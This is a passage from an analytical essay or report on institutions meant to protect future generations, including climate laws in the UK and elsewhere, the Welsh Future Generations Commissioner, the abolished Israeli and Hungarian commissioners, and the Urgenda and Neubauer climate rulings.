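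The Danish council judges each year whether the government has shown that it will meet the target of a 70% cut in emissions by 2030, and the climate minister must bring a programme to parliament annually. All but two small parties backed the agreement behind the 2020 law that set this target, and later governments have kept the target. Lockwood (2021), in *Routes to credible climate commitment*, compared Denmark with Britain and attributed much of the stability of Danish climate policy to the custom of broad agreements between parties. Parties that sign an agreement expect a say in any later change, so a new government cannot easily drop it alone.

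New Zealand copied the British model most closely. Its Climate Change Commission, created in 2019 with support from both main parties, advises on emissions budgets and monitors progress. In 2024 the commission recommended a stronger target for methane, a major issue in New Zealand because of its many cattle and sheep. A centre-right coalition then cut the 2050 methane target from a reduction of 24–47% to one of 14–24%, and announced that the commission would no longer advise on the government's plans for reducing emissions. Another government bill, the *Climate Change Response Amendment Bill* (2026), deals with planning for the effects of climate change, the carbon market and carbon removal. ACT, a junior partner in the coalition, has campaigned to abolish the commission.

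### Cost and accountability

British critics object first to the cost. In a Commons debate in July 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *State of Climate and Nature* (2025), the Conservative energy spokesman Andrew Bowie said that net zero by 2050 could not be achieved without making the country worse off. He added that Britain could not solve a global problem alone, or at the expense of its own workers and bill payers.

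The government's figures support this argument more than the headline net benefit suggests. Its assessment of the seventh budget puts the investment needed at £880 billion over 25 years and the net benefit at £865 billion, compared with abandoning net zero. But that net benefit includes £1,495 billion of avoided climate damage, by far the largest benefit. Without it, the programme would cost about £630 billion more than it returned. Greenhouse gases mix throughout the atmosphere, so most of the damage that Britain's emissions cuts prevent would have fallen on other countries.

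But every country can make the same calculation, and if they all act on it, they will all suffer the damage. The British figures also depend heavily on price assumptions. Excluding climate benefits, the government estimates a net cost of 1.2% of GDP a year, while the committee estimates 0.2%. The committee expects technology to become cheaper more quickly, and its plan relies less on carbon removal. The government also used fuel price projections from 2024, before the war in Iran. By June 2026, gas cost more than in the assessment's high-price case, under which the net benefit rises to £1,035 billion. The 2022 energy crisis alone cost Britain about 2–3% of GDP, so burning less gas has some insurance value.

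Repealing the statutory carbon budgets would not by itself lower energy bills, because other laws impose the levies that pay for wind farms and insulation. A critic can fairly answer that ministers keep passing those laws to meet the budgets.

Ministers propose each carbon budget and Parliament votes on it, so the committee does not formally set policy. But governments have accepted its figure every time, which gives some force to the complaint that an unelected committee sets the direction of policy for decades. Paul Tucker's conditions for delegating power to an agency would rule out handing over a decision like this one, since choosing how fast to replace boilers and cars largely decides who pays. The committee meets those conditions more easily because it can only advise. The timing of the vote is harder to defend, because MPs approve a binding cap before they see the plan for meeting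 it, and so before they know which of their constituents will bear the cost. The government says a good plan takes time to prepare, but it could still publish an outline of the likely measures and their costs before the vote.

### The campaign to repeal the Act

Parliament passed the Act in 2008 by 463 votes to five. MPs also approved the net zero target with a unanimous cheer (Cuff, *Net zero law passes Commons without any objections*). This cross-party agreement ended in October 2025, when the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won a majority at the next election. The party argued that repeal would "put economic growth and cheap energy first" (Murray, *'A reckless decision'*). Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives, has also promised to abandon the 2050 target. Both parties opposed the seventh budget, while Labour, the Liberal Democrats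 and the Greens supported it (Holder, 2026, *'A decisive moment'*).

The Conservatives were turning against a policy they had helped to create. Jill Rutter, a former civil servant, told Carbon Brief that Badenoch was rejecting a Conservative legacy on climate change that went back to Margaret Thatcher. Bowie's website had praised the "landmark" Act. Parallel Parliament's *Energy* (2025) records a Labour MP reading that passage out in the Commons in November 2025, and Bowie confirming that he now wanted to scrap the Act.

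In opposition, the party has been able to do little more than state its position. Sir Christopher Chope, a Conservative MP, introduced a repeal bill in June 2026 (UK Parliament, *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill*, 2026). Bowie had a motion with the same aim on the Commons calendar for 2 September (UK Parliament, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*, 2026). Ten minute rule motions give an MP ten minutes to argue for a new bill, and they seldom produce a law without the government's help.

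The response to the pledge offers some evidence on Lockwood's argument. Business groups criticised it alongside environmental ones, which suggests that the policies built around the Act have created at least some supporters with money at stake. The Act most needed support from Conservative politicians, but its defence in Parliament came from other parties. Holder's *'We urge you to think again'* reports that 124 Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green and Scottish National Party MPs and peers asked Badenoch to reconsider.

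The Act has outlasted seven changes of prime minister and two changes of the party leading the government, but none of the new leaders wanted to abolish it. The next general election is due by August 2029. A hostile government with a majority could repeal the Act through an ordinary bill. The House of Lords could delay the bill by about a year, though by convention it does not block promises from a winning party's manifesto. Repeal would also end the carbon budgets, including the one for 2038 to 2042. Companies deciding now whether to build a heat pump factory have to allow for this, so the threat may discourage investment even if the Conservatives never carry it out.

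## What future-generations commissioners do

A commissioner for future generations has to judge whether public bodies are treating future people fairly in everything they do. This is a broader task than that of a climate committee, which can check its government against the country's emissions. Wales has the leading surviving example of the office, created by the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act* (National Assembly for Wales, 2015). The Act applies to the Welsh ministers and dozens of other bodies, including local councils, health boards, national parks and the National Library.

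### Goals, objectives and audits

The Act sets seven goals for Wales: prosperity, resilience, health, equality, cohesive communities, a vibrant culture with a thriving Welsh language, and global responsibility. Some of the definitions differ from everyday usage. For example, a prosperous Wales must be a low-carbon society that recognises the limits of the global environment.

Each public body must publish objectives designed to maximise its contribution to every goal, and take all reasonable steps to meet them. It must also try to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own. González-Ricoy notes that this wording comes from the UN's Brundtland Commission of 1987. In practice, a body must consider five things, known as the ways of working: the long term, how to prevent problems, how its objectives affect one another, how to collaborate with others,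 and how to involve the public.

Wales's future-generations commissioner must publish a major report at least a year before each election to the Senedd, the country's parliament. Ministers have six months after the election to set their objectives, and must take the report into account when they do. A new government therefore has to consider long-term advice early on, although it can reject that advice.

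The Auditor General for Wales must examine every public body at least once in each cycle to assess whether it followed the Act's principles when it set its objectives and acted on them. The auditor reports the results to the Senedd but cannot order a body to change course.

### What the commissioner can and cannot do

The commissioner may advise public bodies, do research, and formally review how well a body is protecting future people's ability to meet their needs. During a review, the commissioner can demand information and make recommendations. Under the Act, the body must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless it is satisfied that it has good reason not to or chooses another course of action. It must publish its response and explain any refusal.

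This is a strong form of the duty to respond (a legal obligation to answer a watchdog's advice publicly) because the body is expected to comply unless it gives a reason. But the body itself decides whether its reason is good enough. The duty also applies only to recommendations from a formal review, so a minister who receives a critical letter from the commissioner does not have to follow it or publish a reply.

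The commissioner cannot veto a project, delay a bill or fine anyone, and the Act does not let the commissioner take over a decision from the body responsible for it.

A commissioner serves for seven years, longer than a Senedd term. Ministers appoint the commissioner after consulting a Senedd committee, and may dismiss a commissioner only if satisfied that he or she is unfit for the job, or unable or unwilling to do it. This limit on the grounds for dismissal is called for-cause protection, though here ministers judge whether the grounds are met. The office's funding is much less protected. Ministers pay it whatever they think appropriate, approve its staff numbers and can alter its budget estimate before the Senedd sees it. A hostile government could deprive the office of funds without changing the law, which would be much harder to do to a central bank.

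### The case against the M4 relief road

The usual example of the commissioner's influence is a motorway that Wales did not build. In March 2016 the government published draft orders for 23 kilometres of six-lane road south of Newport, to relieve congestion on the M4. The duty to future generations took effect on 1 April. The "black route" would have cost between £1.27 billion and £2 billion and crossed four protected wildlife sites on the Gwent Levels, a historic wetland, according to Smyth's *'You can't legislate for a culture change'*.

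Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, had advised two First Ministers, but she raised concerns about the road within four months of her appointment. Her *Summary Proof of Evidence* (2017) to the public inquiry criticised both the road and the way ministers had chosen it. The idea for the road was more than 25 years old, and she saw little sign that ministers had properly considered public transport or better traffic control. She suspected officials of fitting the ways of working to a decision they had already made. She added that future generations would have to repay the loan, while the quarter of households in south-east Wales without a car, most of them poorer, would not benefit.

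The government's barrister then told the inquiry that there might be trade-offs between the Act's goals. Howe replied in a further letter that a decision had to serve economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being together, and that none of these could override the others (Howe, 2017, *The M4 Corridor Around Newport Public Local Inquiry*). The government said it welcomed her views (BBC, *M4 plan could set dangerous precedent, says commissioner*), but by its closing submission it was calling her suggestion that the road conflicted with the Act "wholly unwarranted" (Clark, 2018, *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*).

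The Act's wording partly supports each side. Bodies must consider whether pursuing one objective may harm another, so the drafters evidently expected conflicts, and few large projects could go ahead if they were never allowed to harm any kind of well-being. But the requirement not to compromise future people's ability to meet their needs reads more like a limit than one consideration among many. In parts of the letter, Howe asked only that each element get "as equal as possible" weight, which is closer to the government's position than the dispute suggested.

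### Why the First Minister cancelled it

After 83 days of hearings, the inspector recommended building the road. Before the government decided, Mark Drakeford replaced Carwyn Jones, whose government had proposed the scheme, as First Minister. In June 2019 Drakeford refused permission for two reasons, either of which he said was sufficient (Drakeford 2019, *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor Around Newport*).

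One reason was that the cabinet had decided in April not to fund the road, given the other demands on its capital budget, and Drakeford could not justify forcing people to sell land for a project with no prospect of going ahead. The cabinet did not dispute the inspector's finding that the road was good value. The other reason was the damage to the wildlife and historic landscape of the Gwent Levels. Drakeford gave this more weight than the inspector had, and would have refused the road even if the money had been available. His letter mentioned the Act only to say that cancelling the road would not breach it.

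In a speech to the Senedd the same day, quoted by Smyth, he said he had read Howe's evidence very carefully but did not share her interpretation. He thought some balancing between the goals was inevitable. Howe welcomed a "brave decision" that she said had taken future generations into account (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019). Later that month she arranged a meeting with the government about their differences over the law (Clark, 2019, *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act*).

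The commissioner therefore got the result she wanted from a First Minister who rejected her reading of the Act. Her evidence may have led him to value the Levels more highly. But conservation groups had also opposed the road, and the lack of money would have stopped it anyway. The change of First Minister may have mattered more than anything she did.

The new law also had a limited effect on other witnesses. A coordinator at Natural Resources Wales, the government's environmental agency and a leading objector, told Smyth that the agency had concentrated on older laws with specific requirements. The coordinator had mentioned the wider duty in the evidence but was nervous about being questioned on it, because nobody had yet tested the duty.

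### What auditors, politicians and judges have found

The Auditor General's first round of examinations, reported in 2020, covered 44 public bodies. Auditors examined specific steps each body was taking towards its objectives and assessed how far it had applied the five ways of working. They found support for the Act's principles but uneven practice. By 2025 the Auditor General had concluded that the Act was not driving the intended system-wide change. Because the audits cover how bodies make decisions, they cannot establish whether the Act will make future people better off.

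In 2021, after taking evidence from public bodies, the Senedd's Public Accounts Committee reported that short-term and late funding settlements made it hard for these bodies to plan ahead. The Welsh Government often gave them only one year's budget at a time, even though it was asking them to think decades ahead.

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2022) of the government called the Act's influence on policy "world leading". This praise deserves some caution because the Act created the commissioner's office and the review was a collaboration with the First Minister. The review's less flattering finding, that success so far owed more to leadership and commitment than to established procedures, is more informative. If so, much of the Act's effect could disappear when the leader changes.

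For the major report published in 2025, the law required the commissioner to consult every public body, along with businesses, trade unions and representatives of residents in each area. The report's recommendations included protected spending on prevention. They indicate what the office thought was still missing, but they do not measure what the Act has achieved.

Courts have offered little help to people who want to enforce the duty. In 2019 a High Court judge refused permission for a challenge to a school closure in Neath Port Talbot and described the duty as "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". A refusal at the permission stage carries little weight as a precedent, so a higher court could still decide differently. For now, the Act depends mainly on publicity and persuasion.

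### A new party in government

Labour led every Welsh government from 1999 until the election of May 2026, after which Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, took office. This was the first change of governing party since the Act was passed. The office of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales has continued to work. In July it published its *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), which has a chapter on reaffirming Wales's commitment to the Act, and its website lists a formal review of Project Ynni for 2026, the *Section 20 Review* (2026). Derek Walker, whom Labour chose to succeed Howe in 2023, remains commissioner under the new government, and his term runs until 2030.

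Ministers soon disagreed with Walker over the M4. On 6 October he urged the government not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). Hours later ministers announced an 18-month study of road improvements around Newport (Nation.Cymru, 2026, *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study*). The options could include a new motorway, although ministers have ruled out the black route. Ames (2026), in *In search of the least best solution*, points out that the review behind the announcement left out tolls and road charging because the government was not pursuing them. Howe had complained in 2017 about a similar narrowing of the options.

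Labour has also changed its position. It cancelled the road, but on 21 October it called for work to begin on a new one, according to *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road* (Groves, 2026). Its leader, Ken Skates, who was the minister who received Howe's first objections in 2016, backs an amended version of the black route (Black, 2026, *A U-turn too far*). After ten years of advice from the commissioner, neither party has ruled out another motorway.

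### Posts in the European Union and the United Nations

Other governments have taken up the idea, but the powers vary. Smyth lists a commissioner that Gibraltar appointed in 2018 and one that Scotland announced in 2021. Glenn Micallef became the European Union's commissioner for intergenerational fairness, youth, culture and sport in December 2024. As a member of the European Commission, the EU's executive, he shares in its collective decisions about which laws to propose, and his brief includes a strategy on fairness between generations. He has more direct access to lawmaking than the Welsh commissioner but is not an independent watchdog, because he would be scrutinising his own colleagues.

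In 2021, the UN Secretary-General endorsed a proposal for a special envoy for future generations, and member states took note of it in their 2024 Declaration on Future Generations. The envoy would advise and raise awareness but would have no authority to bind any country.

### Speaking for people who cannot object

Representatives normally get their authority from the people they represent, who can remove them if they do the job badly. People who are not yet born can neither authorize a commissioner nor remove one, and they cannot object if the commissioner misjudges their interests. A commissioner may also use them as an excuse to avoid obligations to the living, a danger that González-Ricoy takes from the philosopher Karnein.

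The M4 case shows how much people can honestly disagree about what serves the long term. Howe argued that the road would do nothing for poorer households without cars. The equality assessment that Drakeford considered predicted moderate benefits for lone parents and for people in deprived circumstances. Howe and the government both claimed to be serving the long term, and future residents of Newport could not be asked who was right.

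One reply compares future people to an unconscious patient, whom a doctor may treat without consent to protect the patient's interests. The comparison works best where those interests are obvious, so it fits a habitable climate better than a motorway. Elected politicians also make decisions that affect the unborn without their consent, so González-Ricoy thinks that existing institutions need justification just as much as new ones do.

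Limiting the office to advice makes the objection less serious. Some theorists hold that a body without power to coerce hardly needs authorisation. González-Ricoy thinks this goes too far, because a watchdog can still waste public money or exceed its remit, but agrees that coercion requires a stronger justification. This defence applies to the Welsh commissioner, because an elected First Minister made the final decision on the road and could defend it to voters.

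A narrow mandate would also help, because outsiders could more easily tell whether the commissioner was keeping to it. The Welsh office's mandate is broad. Its seven goals range from ecosystems to the Welsh language, and a commissioner can find support in them for a position on almost any policy. The current commissioner wants a pause on all AI data centres in Wales, according to the office's *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*. The drawback of a narrower mandate, as González-Ricoy notes, is that tight instructions and close supervision by politicians reduce the independence and flexibility that justified creating the office.

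The political theorist Graham Smith argues for making public participation part of the office's work, including panels of randomly selected citizens who study and discuss an issue before giving their view. These citizens cannot consent for the unborn either, but they can challenge a commissioner's claims about what future people need, and they are less likely than a single official to share one set of assumptions. The Welsh Act requires consultation, but it gives most seats on the commissioner's advisory panel to other commissioners, officials and representatives of organisations. Smith also expects participation to make an office harder to abolish, because voters would have a reason to defend it.

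## Why the Israeli and Hungarian commissioners were abolished or weakened

Israel and Hungary both gave a future-generations commissioner powers that politicians could not ignore. The Israeli commissioner could delay a bill in parliament, and the Hungarian one could suspend an official decision and go to court. Neither office kept those powers for much more than five years. The Welsh office, which can only advise and demand reasons, has lasted ten. But France and Britain closed much weaker offices, so strong powers may not explain what happened to the Israeli and Hungarian ones.

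### Israel's power to delay

Yosef Lapid, a member of a small liberal party, presented the bill to create the Israeli office to the Knesset, Israel's parliament, in October 2000, and it became law the following March. Its sponsors complained that politicians tend to solve the problems that worry their voters and hope that the rest "will become the problem of another government". They cited the millennium bug, a computer fault that programmers might have prevented if somebody had looked ahead years earlier. The Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations*, a booklet from when the office was running, includes the law and the sponsors' notes.

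The law put the commissioner inside the legislature. Parliamentary staff had to send him every bill, and he told the Speaker which ones mattered for future generations. The committee handling such a bill had to invite him to its debates and give him reasonable time to gather data and prepare an opinion. Members received a summary of that opinion with the bill. He could also demand documents from any body the state auditor inspected, although a minister could withhold them to protect national security, foreign relations or public safety.

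The right to preparation time was in effect a power to delay. According to Rose and Hoffmann (2026), in *Democratic Governance for the Future*, it was most useful against bills that affected the budget and had to pass quickly.

Shlomo Shoham, a former judge who had been legal adviser to a Knesset committee, took the post with up to four staff and about €400,000 a year. Rose and Hoffmann credit the office with 166 legislative initiatives, of which 93 succeeded. The count probably comes from Shoham's own writing, and some of the 93 might have passed without him. The clearest example of his influence is a law that brought disabled children into ordinary schools. Shoham privately threatened government representatives with a delay, and the law passed quickly. It helped children who were already alive, but he had agreed to speak for them as well as for future generations. He also worked on protecting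 the coast, and his campaign against childhood obesity led to legislation.

Shoham seldom threatened to delay bills, and never did so formally. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes him as writing that a commissioner who delays bills "risks drawing antagonism from all sides". He also had to consider that a simple majority could change the law that created his office.

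The Knesset abolished the commission despite his restraint. According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, Naama Teschner, who later reviewed such offices for the Knesset's research centre, gave two reasons. Members objected to the cost, and they felt that the commission had "too much authority to interfere in their work". One member complained that it had mixed up facts with moral judgements, which were for elected politicians to make.

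Shoham had for-cause protection, so the Speaker could remove him only for misconduct, permanent incapacity or a serious criminal conviction, and only after a hearing. That protection did not apply when his five-year term ended in 2006, and the Knesset did not appoint a successor. The law set a period for choosing one, but only "if at all possible", with no penalty for missing it. It also required the Speaker to name a stand-in from the staff, so a vacancy should not have stopped the work. But the post stayed empty until the Knesset formally abolished it in 2010.

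Knesset members have since introduced at least three bills to bring it back. The latest, the 2021 Future Generations Commission Bill (*הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים, התשפ"ב–2021*), would have given the commissioner a single seven-year term and put a retired Supreme Court judge in charge of the selection committee. But it did not guarantee the commissioner time to prepare an opinion, and it would have let a majority of all Knesset members dismiss the commissioner without stated grounds. Perhaps its five sponsors thought that only a weaker office could pass. Rose and Hoffmann still listed the office as defunct in August 2026.

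### Hungary's ombudsman and his lawyers

Hungary's office had broader support at the start. The non-governmental organisation Védegylet (Protect the Future) campaigned for it for years, and a former member, László Sólyom, became president in 2005. Two attempts to get the office through parliament failed. Parliament approved the third almost unanimously at the end of 2007, after supporters agreed to narrow the ombudsman's remit from fairness between generations to the environment.

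The office also had a basis in the constitution, which guaranteed a right to a healthy environment. The Constitutional Court had interpreted this right as requiring the state to preserve the quality of nature for future generations. Sándor Fülöp, whom parliament elected in May 2008, could ask the court to review laws on that basis. He could also suspend an administrative measure that harmed the environment until a review determined whether it was legal. Authorities had 30 days to answer his recommendations, and he could enter a site if irreversible damage was imminent. He had just under €1 million a year and a staff of 34, mostly lawyers.

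Fülöp took complaints from the public, which Shoham's office had no duty to do. In his first 18 months he handled 422 of them and opened 271 investigations. He stopped a change to the development plan for Budapest's 15th district that would have covered more soil and increased pollution, and he made a factory take noise protection measures. He also helped pass laws that strengthened nature conservation against the forestry industry. His office argued that protecting today's environment largely serves future people as well, which is easier to accept for soil and forests than for factory noise.

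The Hungarian commissioner's work brought him into conflict with business interests, including a wealthy supporter of Viktor Orbán, whose alliance won the 2010 election. Ministries sometimes failed to send him draft laws in time.

Only a two-thirds majority of parliament could remove the ombudsman, and Orbán had one. In late 2011, as part of a wider constitutional reform, the governing alliance cut the resources of Fülöp's office and put it under the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, Hungary's general ombudsman. Fülöp resigned in September 2012. The new constitution still provides for a deputy commissioner for future generations. Rose and Hoffmann describe the deputy's responsibilities as formally much the same as before, but the deputy now needs the chief commissioner's agreement to act on them.

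### The deputy since the reform

Gyula Bándi, an environmental lawyer, has held the post since 2017. Parliament elected him by 178 votes to five, according to Daily News Hungary's *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman*. He told members his priorities would include air pollution, soil protection and energy efficiency. Parliament re-elected him for another six years in December 2022, with 163 votes in favour, according to the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights of Hungary's *Dr. Gyula Bándi re-elected as Deputy-Commissioner for Future Generations* (2022). The chief commissioner nominated him both times.

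The deputy's independence therefore depends heavily on the chief's. In 2024 two Hungarian rights groups judged that the chief at the time, Ákos Kozma, had in effect abandoned his role, according to Portfolio's *Hungarian MPs elect new Constitutional Court President, Prosecutor General* (2025). Their concern was human rights, not the environment. But in 2025 the chief's office removed from its website a warning by the deputy for national minorities about a law on protecting "local identity". Népszava's *Az alapvető jogok biztosa tavaly még eltávolította a kirekesztésre figyelmeztető dokumentumokat* (2026) reports that in June 2026, after Orbán had lost power, the chief published a report on essentially the same problem.

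Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in April 2026 (eucrim's *Hungary*, 2026), which gives it the two-thirds majority to restore the ombudsman's independence on its own. In June Magyar announced a new constitution (Junge Welt's *Ungarns Premier kündigt neue Verfassung an*, 2026), which would be an obvious opportunity to do so. So far the government does not appear to have changed the post.

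The Hungarian government has concentrated on a new environmental authority that is due to start work on 1 January 2027. Its tasks include nature conservation, water, climate protection and environmental permits for battery factories (Ancsy, 2026, in *Kormányszóvivő*). At least 50 "green guards" will act against illegal dumping, damage to forests and cruelty to animals. The authority may enforce the law more vigorously than a deputy ombudsman can, but the environment minister, László Gajdos, will direct it (Székely, 2026, in *Új környezetvédelmi csúcsszerv jön létre januártól*), so it cannot act as a watchdog over the government.

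### Comparing eight offices

Rose (2024), in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, compared eight independent offices in democracies to find out whether strong offices are more likely to close. Rose scored each office by counting the design features it had on paper, up to 21. These features cover the tools the office could use (such as proposing laws or going to court), the stages of policymaking it could reach, its access to the different branches of government, and the strength of its legal basis. The score excludes staff and money because they are hard to compare across countries.

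Rose classes an office as strong if it rests on an act of parliament or the constitution and has at least one tool that its target cannot ignore. A tool that only obliges the target to respond is enough, which is why the Welsh commissioner qualifies.

| Office | Years | Score | Class | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, ombudsman | 2008–11 | 19 | Strong | Downgraded to a deputy |
| Israel, commissioner | 2001–06 | 15 | Strong | Left vacant, then abolished |
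| Hungary, deputy | Since 2012 | 13 | Weak | Active |
| Wales, commissioner | Since 2016 | 12 | Strong | Active |
| Canada, commissioner | Since 1996 | Below 12 | Weak | Active |
| Malta, guardian | Since 2012 | Low, equal to the UK | Weak | Active |
| UK, Sustainable Development Commission | 2000–11 | Low, equal to Malta | Weak | Closed |
| France, council | 1993–95 | 6 | Weak | Closed |

The two offices that scored highest for strength have closed, and so has the one that scored lowest. Rose concludes that offices of medium strength seem to last longest. No surviving office can delay a decision or take a case to court. All four offices that closed did so around the time of a change of government. They had lasted 5.5 years on average, ranging from three to ten, while the surviving offices had averaged 15 years by December 2023.

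The gap between those averages is less meaningful than it looks. The surviving bodies still exist, so their average age rises by a year every year until one of them closes. Canada's commissioner also raises that average a great deal, since the other three averaged only about 11 years. Britain's commission lasted longer than the Welsh office had when Rose did the calculation.

With so few cases, the link between strength and closure could also be due to chance. Two of the three strong offices closed, compared with two of the five weak ones. Three offices picked at random from the eight would have a 50% chance of including at least two that closed.

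The results also depend on how we count Hungary's offices. Rose treats the ombudsman and the deputy as separate offices, the first closed and the second still open. Bandi, in *The Hungarian Ombudsman for Future Generations*, describes a single institution active since 2008. On that view, only three of seven offices have closed, and the one with the most power at its creation is still open. Rose's approach seems better to me because an office that needs its superior's permission is a different kind of watchdog.

 

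The deputy's score of 13 shows a limit of the index, which records whether an office has a power but not whether the office is free to use it.

### Will politicians create a strong office?

Some philosophers doubt that a strong office can exist at all, because politicians who neglect the future have no reason to create a body that would stop them. Michael Kates calls this the bootstrap objection.

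Rose tested whether the three strong offices began in conditions that should make politicians more far-sighted. The conditions were a government with few parties, political institutions that are easy to change, strong economic growth, low unemployment and a public that highly values things like environmental protection. Wales met four of the five. Hungary met one and Israel none, yet they created the two most powerful offices.

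This is good evidence against the claim that politicians will never create a strong office. It is weaker evidence that short-termism is no obstacle, because nobody has counted the proposals that failed. Hungary's parliament rejected two proposals and narrowed the third. The offices were strong only compared with other watchdogs, and none could permanently block a law or raise a tax.

Politicians may also agree to a strong office because they expect to be able to get rid of it, so these offices may be easy to create for the same reason they are easy to abolish. Supporters of the Israeli law gave up little by passing it, since a later majority could repeal it as easily as any other law.

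### Why the offices closed

The opposite claim is that politicians will abolish any strong office once it starts to use its powers. Israel fits this claim best, since members of the Knesset cited the commission's authority as a reason for abolishing it. The evidence from Hungary is less direct. Fülöp had made enemies, but Orbán's alliance was rewriting the whole constitution and might have brought the office under closer control anyway. Wales is a counterexample so far, although its commissioner has much less power to obstruct anyone.

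The French and British bodies closed for reasons other than their strength. France's council had only two rather weak tools. Its president resigned in protest when the government decided to test nuclear weapons, and was never replaced. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission had 60 staff but depended on ministers for its funding, which a new government withdrew.

Cost is a plausible reason in the British case, because the government was cutting budgets and the commission was fairly large. Four staff are unlikely to have been a serious expense for the Israeli state. Politicians can also cite cost when they dislike an office for other reasons.

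The loss of a patron fits more of the cases. Lapid left the Knesset in 2006, the year Shoham's term ended. Sólyom's presidency ended in 2010, a year before the Hungarian reform. The Labour Party, which had set up Britain's commission, also lost power in 2010. A new government has little reason to protect its predecessor's project, even a harmless one. But elections are frequent, so many closures would fall near one by coincidence. Some offices also outlast their patrons, as Canada's commissioner has by surviving two changes of governing party.

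More allies might have helped the two commissioners, but the support they had did not protect their offices. Hungary's ombudsman had a campaigning movement behind him and plenty of press coverage, and public support for Israel's commissioner grew after he started work. Graham Smith hopes that public participation will protect such offices, but these two cases are a reason for some caution. Supporters can make abolition unpopular, but they have little influence over a government that has a two-thirds majority and does not need their votes.

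A firmer legal basis raises the number of votes a hostile leader needs to abolish or weaken the office. Only the French and British offices lacked an act of parliament, and both closed. Israel's office had an act, but a simple majority could repeal it. Hungary's had a link to the constitution and a two-thirds rule for dismissal, which would have stopped most governments but not Orbán's. Even a constitutional clause gives little protection if politicians can leave the post empty, as they did in Israel and France. A rule keeping the old commissioner in office until a successor arrived would make it harder to do so.

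Rose recommends medium powers, a strong legal basis and some mutual dependence between the office and the politicians it watches. Mutual dependence is risky, because an office may survive by not challenging anyone. Hungary's deputy has lasted more than three times as long as the independent ombudsman did, but cannot act without a superior's agreement. Malta's guardians were able to benefit from their dependence. The members resigned because their budget was so small, and the government then gave the office more money and staff.

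## Courts that enforce duties to future generations

A parliament that dislikes a commissioner can leave the post empty, as Israel's did, but it cannot easily do without courts. Many countries have written duties to future generations into their constitutions, which override ordinary statutes and, as González-Ricoy points out, are harder to amend. The duties and the judges who apply them therefore remain when a new leader takes office.

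A duty to future generations has little force unless someone is allowed to sue over it, can prove a harm that is decades away, and wins an order that the government obeys. The best-known cases concern climate change, and three of them, from the Netherlands, Germany and the European Court of Human Rights, rest on quite different reasoning.

### The Dutch order to cut emissions by 25%

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the state on behalf of 886 citizens, according to IISD's *Netherlands must prevent dangerous climate change, Dutch top court rules*. The foundation wanted the state ordered to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 40%, or at least 25%, from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The government was working towards an EU-wide cut of 20%. A court in The Hague ordered the 25% cut in 2015, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) rejected the state's last appeal about a year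 before the deadline.

Urgenda easily established its right to sue, because Dutch law lets a foundation sue on behalf of people whose interests are similar enough to pool. It relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects life and private and family life but does not mention the climate. Under earlier rulings, a government must act when it knows of a "real and immediate risk" to people. The state replied that climate change was too global and unspecific to count as such a risk. The judges held that a risk is immediate if it threatens people directly, even if the harm is far off. They cited a Turkish case about pollution that might not appear for 20 to 50 years.

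The case was also easier to prove because the state accepted the climate science. The two sides disagreed about how much one small country had to do. The judges based their answer on a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. In one of the report's scenarios, rich countries as a group cut emissions by 25% to 40% by 2020, which gave a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Climate conferences had endorsed that range many times, but never as a binding rule.

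The Netherlands had itself aimed for a 30% cut until 2011. It then lowered the target and said it would catch up after 2020, but did not explain how. When the appeal court asked, the state conceded that extending the line between its 2030 and 2050 targets back to 2020 would give a 28% cut.

The state also argued that a Dutch emissions cut would make no measurable difference to global temperatures. The court answered that any country could use that argument to avoid its share of the cuts, and that every tonne avoided leaves more room within the total the world can still emit.

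The judgment is weakest where it turns a non-binding target for a group of countries into a legal duty for one of them. The judges argued that the climate treaties hold each country responsible for its own part, and that the Netherlands, with very high emissions per person, had given no reason why it should do less than the group. They ordered only the bottom of the target range and said that courts should set such a minimum only in clear-cut cases. Claimants would have a much weaker case over a danger for which governments had not already endorsed a numerical target.

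### The German argument from later freedom

The German case is usually called *Neubauer*, after one of the people who brought it. The complainants included children, people living near the German coast, and residents of Bangladesh and Nepal. They challenged a 2019 law that required a 55% cut in emissions by 2030 but set no yearly limits after that.

The German Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complainants' claim that the state was failing to protect their lives and property. In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the court explained that it finds a breach of this duty only if the protection is missing, plainly unsuitable or far too weak. A law that aimed for climate neutrality by 2050 was none of these.

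The complainants won instead on the restrictions the state would have to impose on them after 2030. Article 20a of the German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, and the court read it as requiring climate neutrality. Warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide emitted, so this duty weighs more heavily against other rights as the amount a country can still emit shrinks. A future government could lawfully restrict travel, heating or manufacturing in ways that would be unreasonable today. A law that allows high emissions now therefore already limits people's future freedom, and nobody knows how to remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale.

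The longer a country delays cutting emissions, the faster it must cut them later to stay within a fixed limit. Suppose it emits 10 units a year and can emit only 100 more in total. If it starts now and cuts by an equal amount each year, it has 20 years to reach zero. If it waits five years, it will have used half the total and must reach zero in the next ten. If it waits nine years, it will have only two years to reach zero.

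Germany's official environmental advisers had estimated that the country could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2020 and still have a two-thirds chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C. The law allowed the country to emit almost all of this by 2030, leaving barely enough for another year.

The judges thought this estimate too uncertain to justify striking down the 2030 target, which stayed in force. But because the true figure could also be smaller, they required parliament to guard against that possibility. Parliament had until 31 December 2022 to set out how the targets would continue after 2030, and it could not leave the size of the yearly limits entirely to ministers.

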